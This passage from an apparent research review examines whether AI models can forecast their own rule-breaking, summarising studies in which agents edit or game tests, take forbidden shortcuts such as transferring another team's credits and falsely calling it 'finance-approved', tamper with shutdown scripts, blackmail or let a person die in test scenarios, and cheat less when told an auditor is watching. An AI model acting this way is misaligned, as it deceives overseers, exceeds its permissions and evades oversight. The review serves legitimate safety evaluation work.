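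In another of their tasks, models predicted a particular word of an answer they had not yet given and were right between 38% and 60% of the time. Across the tasks, models tended to predict themselves better than other models predicted them. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would appear by chance about 2% of the time. This result is weaker evidence of privileged access because the other models had not trained on the target model's past answers, whereas GPT-4o had trained on Llama's.

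Naphade and colleagues also found a way self-prediction could develop without anyone training for it. They finetuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, to begin its answers to certain prompts with randomly assigned words. The model became better at giving the assigned word when asked what its first word would be, even though that training never included this question. This partly answers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's point that training gives a model little incentive to predict itself, because learning a behaviour may also teach a model to report it. But the model only had to connect one prompt with one word, whereas learning how often it edits tests would require it to combine many different situations.

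Researchers can also test whether models anticipate their own answers without asking them for a forecast. In the Second Chance Game, described in *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, a model sees a multiple-choice question it has already answered, but not its earlier answer. The researchers tell it that its answer was wrong and ask it to choose a different one. To do this reliably, the model has to work out what it would have said. For comparison, on other trials they tell it that its answer was lost and ask it to choose again.

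Several models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, and newer and larger models generally did better. The researchers still call the success limited. Some models may have changed their answers more often only because they were choosing more randomly. Choices did become more random in two of the four models with the necessary data.

### Reporting what drives a choice

To forecast the effect of a lock, an agent needs to know how much the lock matters to its decision. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) studied similar knowledge in *Self-Interpretability*. They finetuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five features, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave each feature a random weight between −100 and +100, and each character always chose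 the option with the higher weighted total. The training examples included the choices but not the weights.

The researchers then used thousands of new choices by the models to estimate the weights the models had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighing each feature. The table gives the correlation between the reported weights and the estimated weights. "Practice" means further finetuning on examples of accurate reports about other characters.

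| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained preferences, before practice | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained preferences, after practice | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences the researchers had not trained, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Preferences the researchers had not trained, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Common sense can't explain the results for the trained preferences, because a character was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. Before the training, the models' guesses correlated with the learned weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. The models also couldn't look back at their choices, which they had made in other conversations. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models inspected their own decision-making. The first round of training may have taught the models to describe the preferences as well as to act on them.

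Of the single-answer experiments, this one gives perhaps the best reason to doubt that models must ignore their circumstances when they forecast their own actions. An agent that could report how heavily it weighs waiting time could use that to forecast how two more approvals would affect its choice between the official form and the forbidden database query.

Macbeth's flats came with a complete list of features, whereas an agent may have to discover the features of its situation as it works. Admitting that delays make it break rules is also unflattering, unlike admitting a preference for low ceilings. And because correlation ignores scale, an agent that reported every weight at a tenth of its true value would score perfectly but badly understate the effect of the delay.

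### Detecting internal activity

A model would need a more demanding kind of self-knowledge to notice what is happening inside its own network. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested this by adding a pattern of activity that represents a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a running model and asking whether it noticed an injected thought. With well-chosen settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, often before writing anything that could have revealed it to them. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable.

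Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model could pass this test just by detecting that something is odd. They couldn't run the experiment on Claude, so they used open models. They also added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, without changing its internal activity. Two models that had done well on the original test often reported an injected thought in these trials too, and they still couldn't distinguish the two kinds of trial when the researchers offered "text manipulation" as a possible answer.

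Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' internal activity. A simple classifier that saw only the input words did as well as the models. When the researchers shuffled the labels so that they no longer matched the meaning of the text, accuracy fell close to that of always guessing the most common label.

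They conclude that there isn't yet good evidence that models monitor their own processing. In their view, self-simulation doesn't count as monitoring, because the model only computes an answer and reports some feature of it. An accurate simulation would still be good enough for developers who want forecasts. Noticing an injected concept would not help an agent predict what it will do with a writable file next week.

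### From answers to actions

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) come closest to the question about affordances, because they asked models to predict the effect of a change. Their software looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses and then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the software renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30.

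The researchers used thousands of such experiments to train models to say whether a given edit would change their behaviour. The models improved on new cases, including prompts from a different source, and on a separate test in which they had to say whether removing a hint planted in a question would change their answer. A different model with the same training did about as well, so the models may have learned a general skill at judging the effects of edits.

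This is encouraging for training agents to forecast better, but predicting the effect of a lock would be harder. In this experiment, the model sees its own response before predicting and only has to answer yes or no. Karvonen and colleagues also kept only clear cases. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if it moved the rate by 15 or less. The 26-point effect of unlocking the test files in the invented example falls between these thresholds, so the test would have excluded it.

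Most of the other tasks have nothing like a lock that limits what the model can do. A model choosing a word or judging a sentence has no tools to gain or lose, every answer takes the same number of steps, and no earlier action could change its options. Some models can predict a single answer quite well, but that is little evidence of whether they would account for tool access, friction or opportunity.

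Developers could adapt the design by saving an agent's prompt just before a decision and making two versions that differ only in whether the test files are writable. For each version, they could ask one copy of the model how likely it is to edit the tests as its next step, and let other copies take that step. A model that simulates itself should do well on this test, since it has the full prompt and only one action to predict. If its forecasts barely changed between versions while its actions changed a lot, that would be strong evidence for the hypothesis. If its forecasts changed as much as its actions did, developers would still need to test whether the model could predict this difference before the run began, from only a description of the situation.

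## Experiments on forecasting behaviour across situations

A developer who wants to know where an agent is likely to break a rule needs forecasts that rise and fall correctly from one situation to another. Blandfort and Pawar ran the largest test of such forecasts so far, covering nine behavioural evaluations and twelve model entries. Six entries are small or mid-sized models, and the other six are three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each tested with and without a short period of reasoning before answering.

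### How the study worked

In five of the evaluations, a model only answers questions. These measure how accurate its answers are, how often it drops a correct answer when a user objects, how often it lies under pressure, how often it picks an option it believes is wrong because that option earns more points, and whether its decisions about loans or jobs depend on the applicant's demographics. The other four involve agents, which might handle an airline's bookings or read a company's email.

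Each evaluation measures how often a model shows a behaviour in each of several conditions. In the test with the objecting user, the conditions are exam subjects, so a good forecast would identify the subjects where the model gives in most often.

Blandfort and Pawar compared fifteen ways of forecasting these rates. The methods differed in how much information the forecaster received, from a short description of the situation to the exact test items, and in whether the question was about "you" or "capable AI agents in general". Some did not involve querying the tested model.

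Measurement noise limits how well any forecast can score. In the airline evaluation, each task's rate is measured from eight runs, so if the true rate is 30%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Even forecasts that matched every true rate would not correlate perfectly with the measured rates. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the highest correlation such forecasts could reach, which they call the noise ceiling, and left out cases where it was below about 0.71.

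The researchers also chose the wording for each method using one part of the data, wrote down their predictions, and then scored the rest once, to avoid picking the most convenient analysis afterwards. Nine of the 13 predictions held as written, one held in part, and three failed.

### What the forecasts tracked

The table gives the average correlation between forecast and measured rates.

| Who forecasts, and about whom | What the forecaster sees | Correlation |
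|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | Short description | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | Short description | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself | Its own rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Another model, about the tested model | The tested model's rates in other conditions | 0.28 |
| The model, about itself | Exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | Exact test items | 0.28 |
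| Average of other models, each about itself | Exact test items | 0.35 |
| No forecast: average of other models' measured rates | – | 0.53 |

Seeing the exact items raised the correlation between self-forecasts and actual behaviour from 0.04 to 0.24. Forecasts therefore reflect the situation to some extent, at least when the model can read it in full. But the correlation was still low, and in the median case, forecasts made with the items reached only 27% of the highest correlation possible given measurement noise.

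The improvement also had little to do with self-knowledge. Asking about AI agents in general worked about as well as asking about "you", and the gap between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be noise. Blandfort and Pawar found that each model's item-informed forecasts correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of other models. The average of other models' self-forecasts predicted a model's behaviour even better, though part of that advantage may come from averaging, which cancels random errors.

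The best predictor of a model's behaviour was what other models did in the same conditions, which shows how much of the variation comes from the situations. On the test that offers points for wrong answers, other models' behaviour correlated at 0.89 with the tested model's. Most models gave in to the same incentives, but their forecasts of their own behaviour correlated with this pattern at only 0.29, even when they were given the exact items. Predicting from other models takes more work than asking for a self-forecast, because someone has to run those models in the same conditions first.

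More capable models weren't clearly better at forecasting. On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, frontier models' item-informed forecasts had an average correlation of 0.36, against 0.32 for the smaller models. The data can't rule out a modest improvement, and these frontier models are no longer the newest.

### Policies instead of frequencies

Forecasts were also more favourable overall when the question asked about "you" rather than AI agents in general. Asking about "you" lowered forecasts of misconduct by 15 percentage points when models saw a short description, and by nine when they saw the exact items. It raised forecasts on the accuracy test, where a higher rate is better, so the shift isn't just a general preference for low numbers. Blandfort and Pawar planned this comparison only after they had seen the test results, so it is weaker evidence than their main findings.

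The answers of the six smaller models suggest how the difference arises. When Blandfort and Pawar asked what "you" would do, 72% of the individual answers were exactly zero. The share was 49% when they changed only the final question, to ask about agents in general. They interpret many of the zeros as statements of policy, in which a model asked "would you" writes that it would not do such a thing and gives 0%. When asked about a typical assistant, the same model estimates a frequency using information about how assistants behave.

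This is close to the mechanism in the hypothesis, because a model that answers with its policy can be expected to give the same answer before and after someone unlocks a file. But the policy answers distorted the ordering of situations less than one might expect. After Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the whole description so that it no longer addressed the model as "you", the two questions predicted behaviour equally well.

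Describing a temptation in more detail can even move a forecast in the wrong direction. In one experiment, Blandfort and Pawar added an explanation of how each test measures the behaviour. For the points test, the explanation made clear that the behaviour was picking a wrong answer for points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average forecast fell from 75% to zero, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 44% to 8%. A developer who tells an agent "the test files are writable, so you could cheat" might therefore get a lower forecast than one who doesn't mention the files, even though writable files make cheating more common.

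When asked in slang whether it would use a harmful tool, and told that models do this all the time, Llama 4 Maverick predicted that it sometimes would, and its forecasts then correlated with its behaviour at about 0.47. The same wording didn't have this effect on the other models.

### Evaluations with agents

Forecasts were generally poor on the four agent evaluations, which are the most relevant to tools and shortcuts. The table gives the correlations and the number of conditions used for scoring. All its forecasts come from models that had seen the test items.

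| | PropensityBench | Airline: rule-breaking | Airline: handing over to a human | Agentic misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | 10 | 7 | 7 | 24 |
| The model, about itself | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | 0.43 | −0.09 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Other models, each about itself | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Other models' measured rates | 0.46 | −0.09 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

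These figures are rough because they come from only seven conditions. Two unrelated lists of seven numbers will have a correlation above 0.75 or below −0.75 about one time in twenty. Averaging over models helps only partly, because all the models face the same conditions.

In PropensityBench, the agent chooses between a safe tool and a forbidden one, and each condition is a particular task in a particular workplace, such as one in cybersecurity. The conditions differ in subject, in the agent's role and in the harm the forbidden tool would do, but that tool is always available. The test applies six kinds of pressure, but Blandfort and Pawar combined the runs under all six into one rate per task, so their scores don't measure whether a model foresees the effect of any one kind.

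PropensityBench also has the widest gap between the two questions: forecasts about agents in general correlated with behaviour at 0.43, and forecasts about "you" at 0.06. This resembles the jigsaw experiment, in which students foresaw the effect of a group on others but not on themselves. The result is suggestive at best, because the gap was much smaller (correlations of 0.24 and 0.14) on the data that Blandfort and Pawar had used to choose their wording.

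The two airline measures come from the same runs of τ²-bench, a test in which the agent serves customers under a policy of about 1,300 words. A simulated customer repeatedly demands something that the policy forbids. The booking system doesn't enforce the policy, so the agent can always make the forbidden change. The measures are how often it does so and how often it passes the customer to a human. The conditions differ in what the customer wants and which rule forbids it, but here too the agent's tool access stays the same.

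Self-knowledge would be most valuable for the rule-breaking measure. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that about 97% of the reliable variation in it is specific to each model, so other models' behaviour is no guide. Yet the models' own forecasts were nearly useless too. When given only a short description, models also underestimated how often they would hand a customer over, by 38 points on average. Handing over is often the right thing to do and hardly counts as misconduct. Perhaps models expect to deal with customers themselves because people usually describe a capable assistant that way.

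The agentic misalignment evaluation comes closest to varying an affordance. In its scenarios, which Anthropic wrote, an agent that reads a company's email can blackmail someone, leak documents or let a person die. The 24 conditions combine these scenarios with different goals for the agent and different threats to it. A threat changes how useful the harmful action is, which is part of what makes the action an opportunity. For example, blackmail is more useful to an agent that is about to be replaced.

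The forecasting model was given the full text of these scenarios, about 12,000 characters of instructions and email. Its forecasts of its own misbehaviour were still at or near 0% in almost every condition, although some models let the person die in as many as 85% of runs. On average the forecasts were 33 percentage points too low. They barely changed between conditions with very different rates of misbehaviour, as the hypothesis predicts. But the scenarios differ in the kind of harm as well as in the threat, and the correlations don't separate the effects of the two. Blandfort and Pawar have released their forecasts and measurements, so other researchers could compare conditions with the same scenario but different threats.

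The most resource-intensive of the fifteen methods worked much better here. Blandfort and Pawar had another model write new scenarios from a short description, then measured how the tested model behaved in them. Its behaviour in the new scenarios correlated with its behaviour in the original ones at 0.56. When the scenario-writing model was also given the original material, the correlation dropped to 0.27, because the new scenarios copied the look of an inbox but rarely recreated the situation that led to harmful choices. Across all nine evaluations, though, the method's average correlation was only 0.14.

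These results have three limits as evidence about affordances. First, forecasters in PropensityBench and the airline tests saw only the start of a run, so they could hardly guess what an airline customer would write 20 steps later.

Another limitation is that several frontier models hardly ever misbehaved. GPT-5.5 never used a forbidden tool in the PropensityBench tasks used for scoring, and neither it nor Claude Sonnet 5 took a harmful action in the misalignment scenarios. None of the changes to the situation affected their behaviour in those conditions, so a forecast of 0% was always right. We therefore can't tell whether these models' forecasts would reflect a change that did affect their behaviour.

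The most important limitation is that the conditions differ in many ways at once. Suppose one airline customer wants a refund after a death in the family and another wants a free upgrade. If an agent correctly forecasts that it will bend the rules more often for the first customer, it may be taking into account sympathy, money, the wording of the rule or the number of steps involved. It could predict this difference well and still fail to predict how its behaviour would change if it lost its refund tool.

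In the points test, Blandfort and Pawar also measured how often models picked the same wrong options when the questions didn't mention points. This allows a cleaner comparison, because it removes the reason to cheat and leaves the questions otherwise unchanged. However, they used it only to check how many of the wrong answers were honest mistakes. The models forecast their behaviour just for the version with points, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have predicted the difference.

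### Training on a behavioural record

Blandfort and Pawar tested whether finetuning could improve models' predictions of their own behaviour. They measured how often four models answered "yes" to many families of questions, then finetuned each model to state its own rates. All four became better at predicting their own tendencies on question families left out of the training. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the correlation between stated and measured rates rose from −0.17 to 0.72.

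However, the training also changed the behaviour that the models were learning to predict. For Llama 3.3 70B, the tendency moved by an average of 27 percentage points, so the finetuned model's forecasts partly reflected its behaviour before training. For Gemma 4 31B, the change was only about five points, so its forecasts remained nearly up to date. A coding agent might have the same problem. If it edits tests in 30% of runs, and learning to report this lowers the rate to 15%, its new forecast of 30% is wrong. The developer would have to measure the behaviour and train the agent again, perhaps several times, until the forecasts matched the behaviour.

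The finetuned models' gains were also narrow. Their forecasts from a short description improved on the test of demographic bias, but not consistently on the others, and their item-informed forecasts didn't improve consistently on any test. Part of the gain on the bias test arose because finetuning made the models behave more like other models, so they were easier for any forecaster to predict.

Blandfort and Pawar also trained models to predict features of their answers to single prompts, as Binder and colleagues had done. Llama's accuracy on new prompts rose from 46% to 74%, but the average correlation for its forecasts of rates across situations rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Results for three other model families were similar. Success at predicting a single answer is therefore poor evidence that a model can forecast its behaviour in general.

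One hypothesis is that a model can learn to report its next answer because it computes that answer anyway, but can only memorise a rate for each family of questions.

### When self-reports do predict behaviour

Other researchers have found closer links between what models report about themselves and what they do. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) suspected that earlier studies had failed to find close links because they used personality questionnaires, which measure broad traits such as agreeableness. Even in people, these traits predict specific actions only weakly. The researchers instead adapted the theory of planned behaviour from psychology, in which people's attitudes and their sense of what others expect and of their own control shape a specific intention, which then leads to action. A typical item asks whether the language model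 intends to flip cards carefully in a particular card game.

Eleven models answered questionnaires of this kind and did four tasks. They gambled in a card game, faced a user who disagreed with them about a moral dilemma, rated their confidence in factual answers, and sorted words in a test of stereotypes. In one version of the experiment, the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, while in the other, the model did the task in a new conversation without the questionnaire.

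| Task | Correlation, same conversation | Correlation, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in factual answers | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Giving in to disagreement | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Within one conversation, the average for the first three tasks was 0.40, about as high as psychologists find for people's intentions. Personality questionnaires predicted almost nothing. The figures for stereotypes were negative because models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias made more stereotyped associations.

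As in the voting experiment, asking the questions first seems to have changed behaviour in the task with the disagreeing user. When the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, models still gave similar answers but behaved differently in the task. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire had influenced the behaviour it seemed to predict. Giving the models detailed personas made their self-reports steadier but did not restore the link between those reports and behaviour.

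A developer normally asks for a forecast in one conversation and runs the agent in another, so the figures for separate conversations are the relevant ones. Only two of the eleven models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations. The result for confidence is still encouraging, because it shows that a model's answers to a well-aimed question can predict some of its behaviour in a new conversation. But none of the tasks involved tools, and the runs differed in random seed, temperature, instructions and questionnaire version, so the correlations don't measure whether a model can predict how a change in the task itself would affect its behaviour.

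The task with the disagreeing user offers some indirect support for the hypothesis. Removing the questionnaire changed the model's behaviour, but its self-reports mostly stayed the same. However, the removal changed only the text in the prompt, not what the model was able to do.

Preferences are another kind of self-report. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) showed five frontier models pairs of entities, drawn from 72 that a user might donate to, and asked them to choose one from each pair. The ranking implied by each model's choices closely matched the one it gave when asked to rank the entities directly. In separate queries, users asked which of two entities to support. The models' advice followed their preferences almost perfectly, with correlations from 0.94 to 0.98, though they hadn't been told to act on those preferences. They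 also refused to give advice more often when the question involved entities they liked less, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.83.

The link weakened when the models had to perform tasks. Slama and colleagues told them that correct answers to reading questions would win money for a particular entity. Two models were more accurate for entities they preferred, by less than one percentage point, one showed some sign of the opposite, and two showed no clear effect. The experiment with agents that used a command line and web search to work on harder problems found no effect, but it was too small to detect a slight one.

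Asking a model for advice about donations is almost the same as asking which of two entities it prefers, so the high correlations are expected from Ajzen and Fishbein's review. These correlations give little reason to expect that a model's attitude to cheating will predict what it does after forty failed fixes. The preferences also contained no information about the models' tools, since every agent had the same ones.

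Small changes in how models are questioned can also determine whether their stated values correlate with their choices. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared the values that 24 models endorsed with the choices they made in dilemmas. The two agreed much better when models could answer "neutral" or abstain while stating their values, because this removed weak preferences. When models could also abstain in the dilemmas, so many did that the correlation fell to around zero or below. Reminding the models of their stated values before the dilemmas did not reliably make their choices match those values.

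Models' questionnaire answers can differ from their behaviour in games in a consistent direction. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment when they answered questionnaires than when they played. Every model tested showed this difference for the environment.

### Effects of pressure

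The criminology paper *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) contains a possible counterexample to the hypothesis. Its pilot study asked 13 models whether they would prefer one candy now or three in two days. All of them chose to wait, but they all switched to one candy now after reading that they were under pressure and did not want to wait. Every model, including one that wrote that "pressure changes the math", attributed the switch to its situation.

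Ozer and Nti don't treat the switch as a finding, because the prompt had told the models what to prefer. The models did appear to account for their circumstances, but they were explaining a choice they had already made, which is much easier than predicting one.

The main experiments allow a better comparison. In the first, seven models faced workplace dilemmas, such as whether to mark a failing test as skipped to make the results look clean. Ozer and Nti used five rising levels of pressure: none, a deadline, an impossible task, repeated failure with criticism, and a threat of shutdown. When the models answered as themselves, they chose the shortcut in one of 700 cases, so their answers hardly varied with pressure.

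When Ozer and Nti asked the same models to assume human impulses such as stress and fear, the models chose the shortcut in 64 of 700 cases, and each step of pressure raised the odds of choosing it by 40%. Two models accounted for almost all of this. DeepSeek V4 Pro chose the shortcut in 25% of dilemmas without pressure and 65% under a threat of shutdown. So at least some models associate pressure with cutting corners, but don't apply this to themselves unless someone tells them to imagine being human.

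Ozer and Nti then gave five of the models 20 small coding tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification. They told the models to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that the task would count as accepted when all tests passed. A run counted as cheating if the agent edited the test file or wrote code to satisfy the faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, while Qwen3.7-Plus cheated in 69% of runs and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86%, although it had not chosen a shortcut in any of its 200 dilemmas.

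The models' answers did not match how pressure affected cheating. Among the three models that cheated, the rate was 68% without pressure, 86% after repeated failure and criticism, and 67% under a threat of shutdown. When the models answered as themselves, they missed the effect of failure. They gave the most weight to the shutdown threat when answering as if they had human impulses, but that threat had no measurable effect on the agents. This breakdown by type of pressure was not preregistered. The preregistered test combined both types, and its result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

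The study therefore doesn't count strongly for or against the hypothesis. The models chose between two options and never estimated how often they would cheat. The dilemmas also differed from the coding tasks, so a model could have answered honestly about a dilemma and behaved differently in a coding task. In particular, GPT-5.6 never edited the test file, which was the one thing the instructions explicitly forbade, but changed its own code until the faulty test passed. If asked whether it would edit the tests, it could correctly have said no.

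A change to the instructions had by far the largest effect. Ozer and Nti added a passage explaining that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test and that reporting the conflict is acceptable. With this passage, none of the seven models cheated in 280 runs. In the matching runs without it, the five models that ever cheated did so 88% of the time. A forecaster who looked only at the rules would have had a good chance of predicting this effect, so giving weight to stated commitments is a mistake only when it leaves too little weight for other factors.

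Ozer and Nti gave language models a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. Adding a sentence about pressure raised the models' measured impatience 2.8-fold in a new conversation, but 12.6-fold when it followed a first round of the same questions. The models seem to have taken the repeated questions as a request for different answers. An agent that forecasts a 5% chance of an action when files are locked, and then 30% when they are writable, may likewise be responding to being asked twice in the same conversation.

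### What no study has tested

Ozer and Nti also changed something that does count as an affordance, the opportunity to cheat unnoticed. In half of the original runs, they reduced it by telling the agent that a human auditor would review every change to the files. The effect varied widely between models. GPT-5.6 cheated in 97% of runs without the notice and 75% with it. For Kimi K3, which they added later, the rate fell from 95% to 43%. DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini 3.6 Flash responded little or not at all, and the planned test across the original five models was not significant after correction.

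They did not ask the models to predict any of this, and the dilemmas never mentioned an auditor, so there is no forecast to compare with the change in behaviour. No published experiment appears to have changed only an agent's tool access, friction or opportunity and measured how far its self-forecast moved.

The experiment with the auditor's notice would have needed only a small addition to test forecasts as well. For Kimi, the notice cut the odds of cheating by a factor of about 25. Before the runs, a researcher could have described the task to separate copies of Kimi, with and without the notice, and asked each how often it would write code to satisfy the faulty test. Forecasts of 0% in both cases would fit the hypothesis. Forecasts of 20% without the notice and 1% with it would both be far too low, but they would predict the notice's effect on the odds almost exactly.

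## Experiments on how surroundings change behaviour

Ignoring an affordance can make a forecast wrong only if the affordance changes what the agent does. In Ozer and Nti's coding tasks, a forecast that ignored the auditor's notice would have been badly wrong for Kimi K3 but roughly right for DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini. Researchers have measured many more effects of this kind, and the effects of rules, goals and threats.

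### Seven tasks in eight versions

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, separated what an agent can do from what its instructions say. They built seven tasks that a remote worker might do from a command line, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. For example, an agent that must submit a computing job before a deadline can request a larger quota or use an account that isn't its own. An agent whose machine is due to be switched off can ask for an extension or tamper with the shutdown script. The prompt never mentions the shortcut, so the agent has to find it among the files, logs and tools.

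Ten models did each version of each task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. Software checked the final state of the files and accounts, not what the agent wrote, and the researchers corrected two of the results by hand. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Readers can calculate the count for each version from this total and the published comparisons between versions.

| Version | Shortcuts in 210 runs | Odds compared with baseline |
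|---|---|---|
| Baseline: rules forbid the shortcut, official route works | 4 (1.9%) | 1 |
| Someone is watching the agent | 6 (2.9%) | 1.5 |
| The rules are vague | 14 (6.7%) | 3.7 |
| The stakes are critical | 4 (1.9%) | 1 |
| The stakes are critical and existential | 3 (1.4%) | 0.7 |
| The rules permit the shortcut | 17 (8.1%) | 4.5 |
| The rules permit the shortcut, but it is useless | 1 (0.5%) | 0.2 |
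| Rules forbid the shortcut, official route doesn't work | 37 (17.6%) | 11 |

Blocking the official route, the most extreme form of friction, had the largest effect, raising the rate of taking the shortcut by 15.7 percentage points. The rule stayed the same, but the agent could no longer finish the task without breaking it. The odds of taking the shortcut rose 11-fold, about as much as in the invented example when the developers unlocked the test files. But with only four baseline cases, the true factor could be anywhere from about 4 to 32, even if all the runs are treated as independent.

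When the rules permitted the shortcut, agents took it 17 times if it helped with the task and once if it didn't. This fits the idea that an action has to be useful to count as an opportunity. But because the shortcut was allowed in both versions, the result doesn't show that usefulness leads agents to break rules.

Calling the stakes critical made no difference to the count, which was four cases in each version. With so few cases, the data are also compatible with a fourfold rise or fall in the odds, so they can't rule out a moderate effect. They do make it unlikely that high stakes matter as much as a blocked route.

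In one task, an agent has to stop a shortage of credits from slowing down a team's cloud services. The official procedure is to scale the services down, request a budget extension and record the outcome. The agent also has a tool that can take credits from another team. In the baseline version, the policy forbids such transfers without approval from the finance department, and the agent can complete the task without a transfer. Other versions change the policy to permit transfers, or make a transfer irrelevant to success.

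In the blocked version, the team has no credits, is 900 short and has six hours before its services slow down. Scaling down reduces the shortfall to 500, but the extension takes 72 hours to process. In one run, GPT-5.5 tried both measures, reported the remaining shortfall and left the task incomplete. In the same situation, GLM-5.1 transferred 500 credits from the other team and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the accounts later. In a run with vague rules, Gemini 3 Flash made a transfer and described it as "finance-approved", though nobody had approved it.

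These runs also show why an agent might fail to foresee its shortcuts. A later review confirmed 83 of the 86 cases, and in 74 of them the agent had tried the official route first. The agent was usually tempted after it met an obstacle, which a forecaster would know about only if somebody had described it.

Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took a shortcut. A forecast close to 0% in all eight versions would have been right for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, because blocking the route did not change how often they took shortcuts.

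In a follow-up, the two Gemini models repeated the three tasks that had produced the most shortcuts, with the official route blocked. They took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A general reminder to report obstacles, a specific rule in the prompt, and a tool for reporting that they were stuck each cut this to 4 of 18. In the tool condition, such a report counted as finishing the task. Adding this affordance therefore reduced shortcuts by the same amount as adding written instructions, although with only 18 runs per condition, the true effects could still differ a lot.

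### Twelve factors in eleven environments

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, ran a much larger experiment at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), collecting 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 environments. In one environment, an assistant sorts messages for a chief executive and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. In another, a spam filter can discard a security alert about an AI system. The researchers call such actions unsanctioned behaviour.

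They varied 12 factors, choosing the value of each one at random and independently for every sample. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each factor contributed:

probability of unsanctioned behaviour = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂))

The number b is a starting point for a particular model in a particular environment, and each c is the contribution of one factor's current setting. Their sum is the log-odds of the behaviour. If switching a factor on adds 0.41 to the sum, it multiplies the odds by e^0.41, or about 1.5. This would raise a 10% rate to 14%, or a 50% rate to 60%. The formula assumes that a factor has the same effect on the log-odds whatever the other factors are. The researchers tested a few combinations and found no significant exceptions.

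Four factors had the largest effects. Two were whether the agent's instructions gave it a goal, such as putting business results first, and whether the company's messages showed people pursuing something that conflicted with that goal. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* gives an odds ratio of roughly 1.5 for each of these two. The others were whether the developer had told the agent to avoid actions people wouldn't want, and whether the developer had told it to work independently or to consult people.

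Few of the 12 factors are affordances. The clearest are oversight (whether a person will review the agent's actions) and efficacy (whether the unsanctioned action would achieve anything). Both determine whether the agent has an opportunity. Whether people can read the agent's reasoning also affects its chance of going unnoticed, and a threat to replace the agent can make the action more useful to it. None of the factors gave the agent more or fewer tools, added steps to an action or blocked the permitted route.

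The affordances it did vary had small effects on average. In analyses of a single model in a single environment, oversight and efficacy had clear effects less often than goals did, and those effects were less often in the expected direction. So a forecast based mainly on stated commitments may sometimes be right. An agent that expected to misbehave less when told to consult people, but just as much whether or not someone would check its work, would have matched the average pattern fairly well.

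But an average can hide large effects in individual models. If a factor multiplied one model's odds by ten and left five others unchanged, the average effect in log-odds would be equivalent to multiplying the odds by about 1.5. A forecast of no change would be close to that average, but it would miss the tenfold change in the one model.

The agents may also have missed some of the affordances. In one version of an email task, the user's calendar included a meeting with the recipient later that day, so the recipient could hear the news even if the agent didn't send the email. An agent could easily overlook this detail, whereas conflicts between goals often took up several paragraphs. Järviniemi and colleagues didn't systematically measure what the models believed about the effects of their actions, so they can't tell whether an agent ignored efficacy or didn't notice it.

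The large effect of conflicting goals should also be treated with caution, because it came mostly from recent Claude models in an environment where a user asked the agent to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The agent often asked the user to confirm first, which counted as unsanctioned because the decision was urgent. When the researchers excluded this environment and three other ambiguous ones, the effects of goals and goal conflicts shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models. The effects of most other factors, including the instructions, barely changed.

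### Tool access and friction

The closest real counterpart to the invented test files is *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025). Its tests are taken from existing coding tasks and altered to contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The instructions forbade changing the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it found a faulty one. GPT-5 still cheated on 54% of one set of tasks drawn from real software projects.

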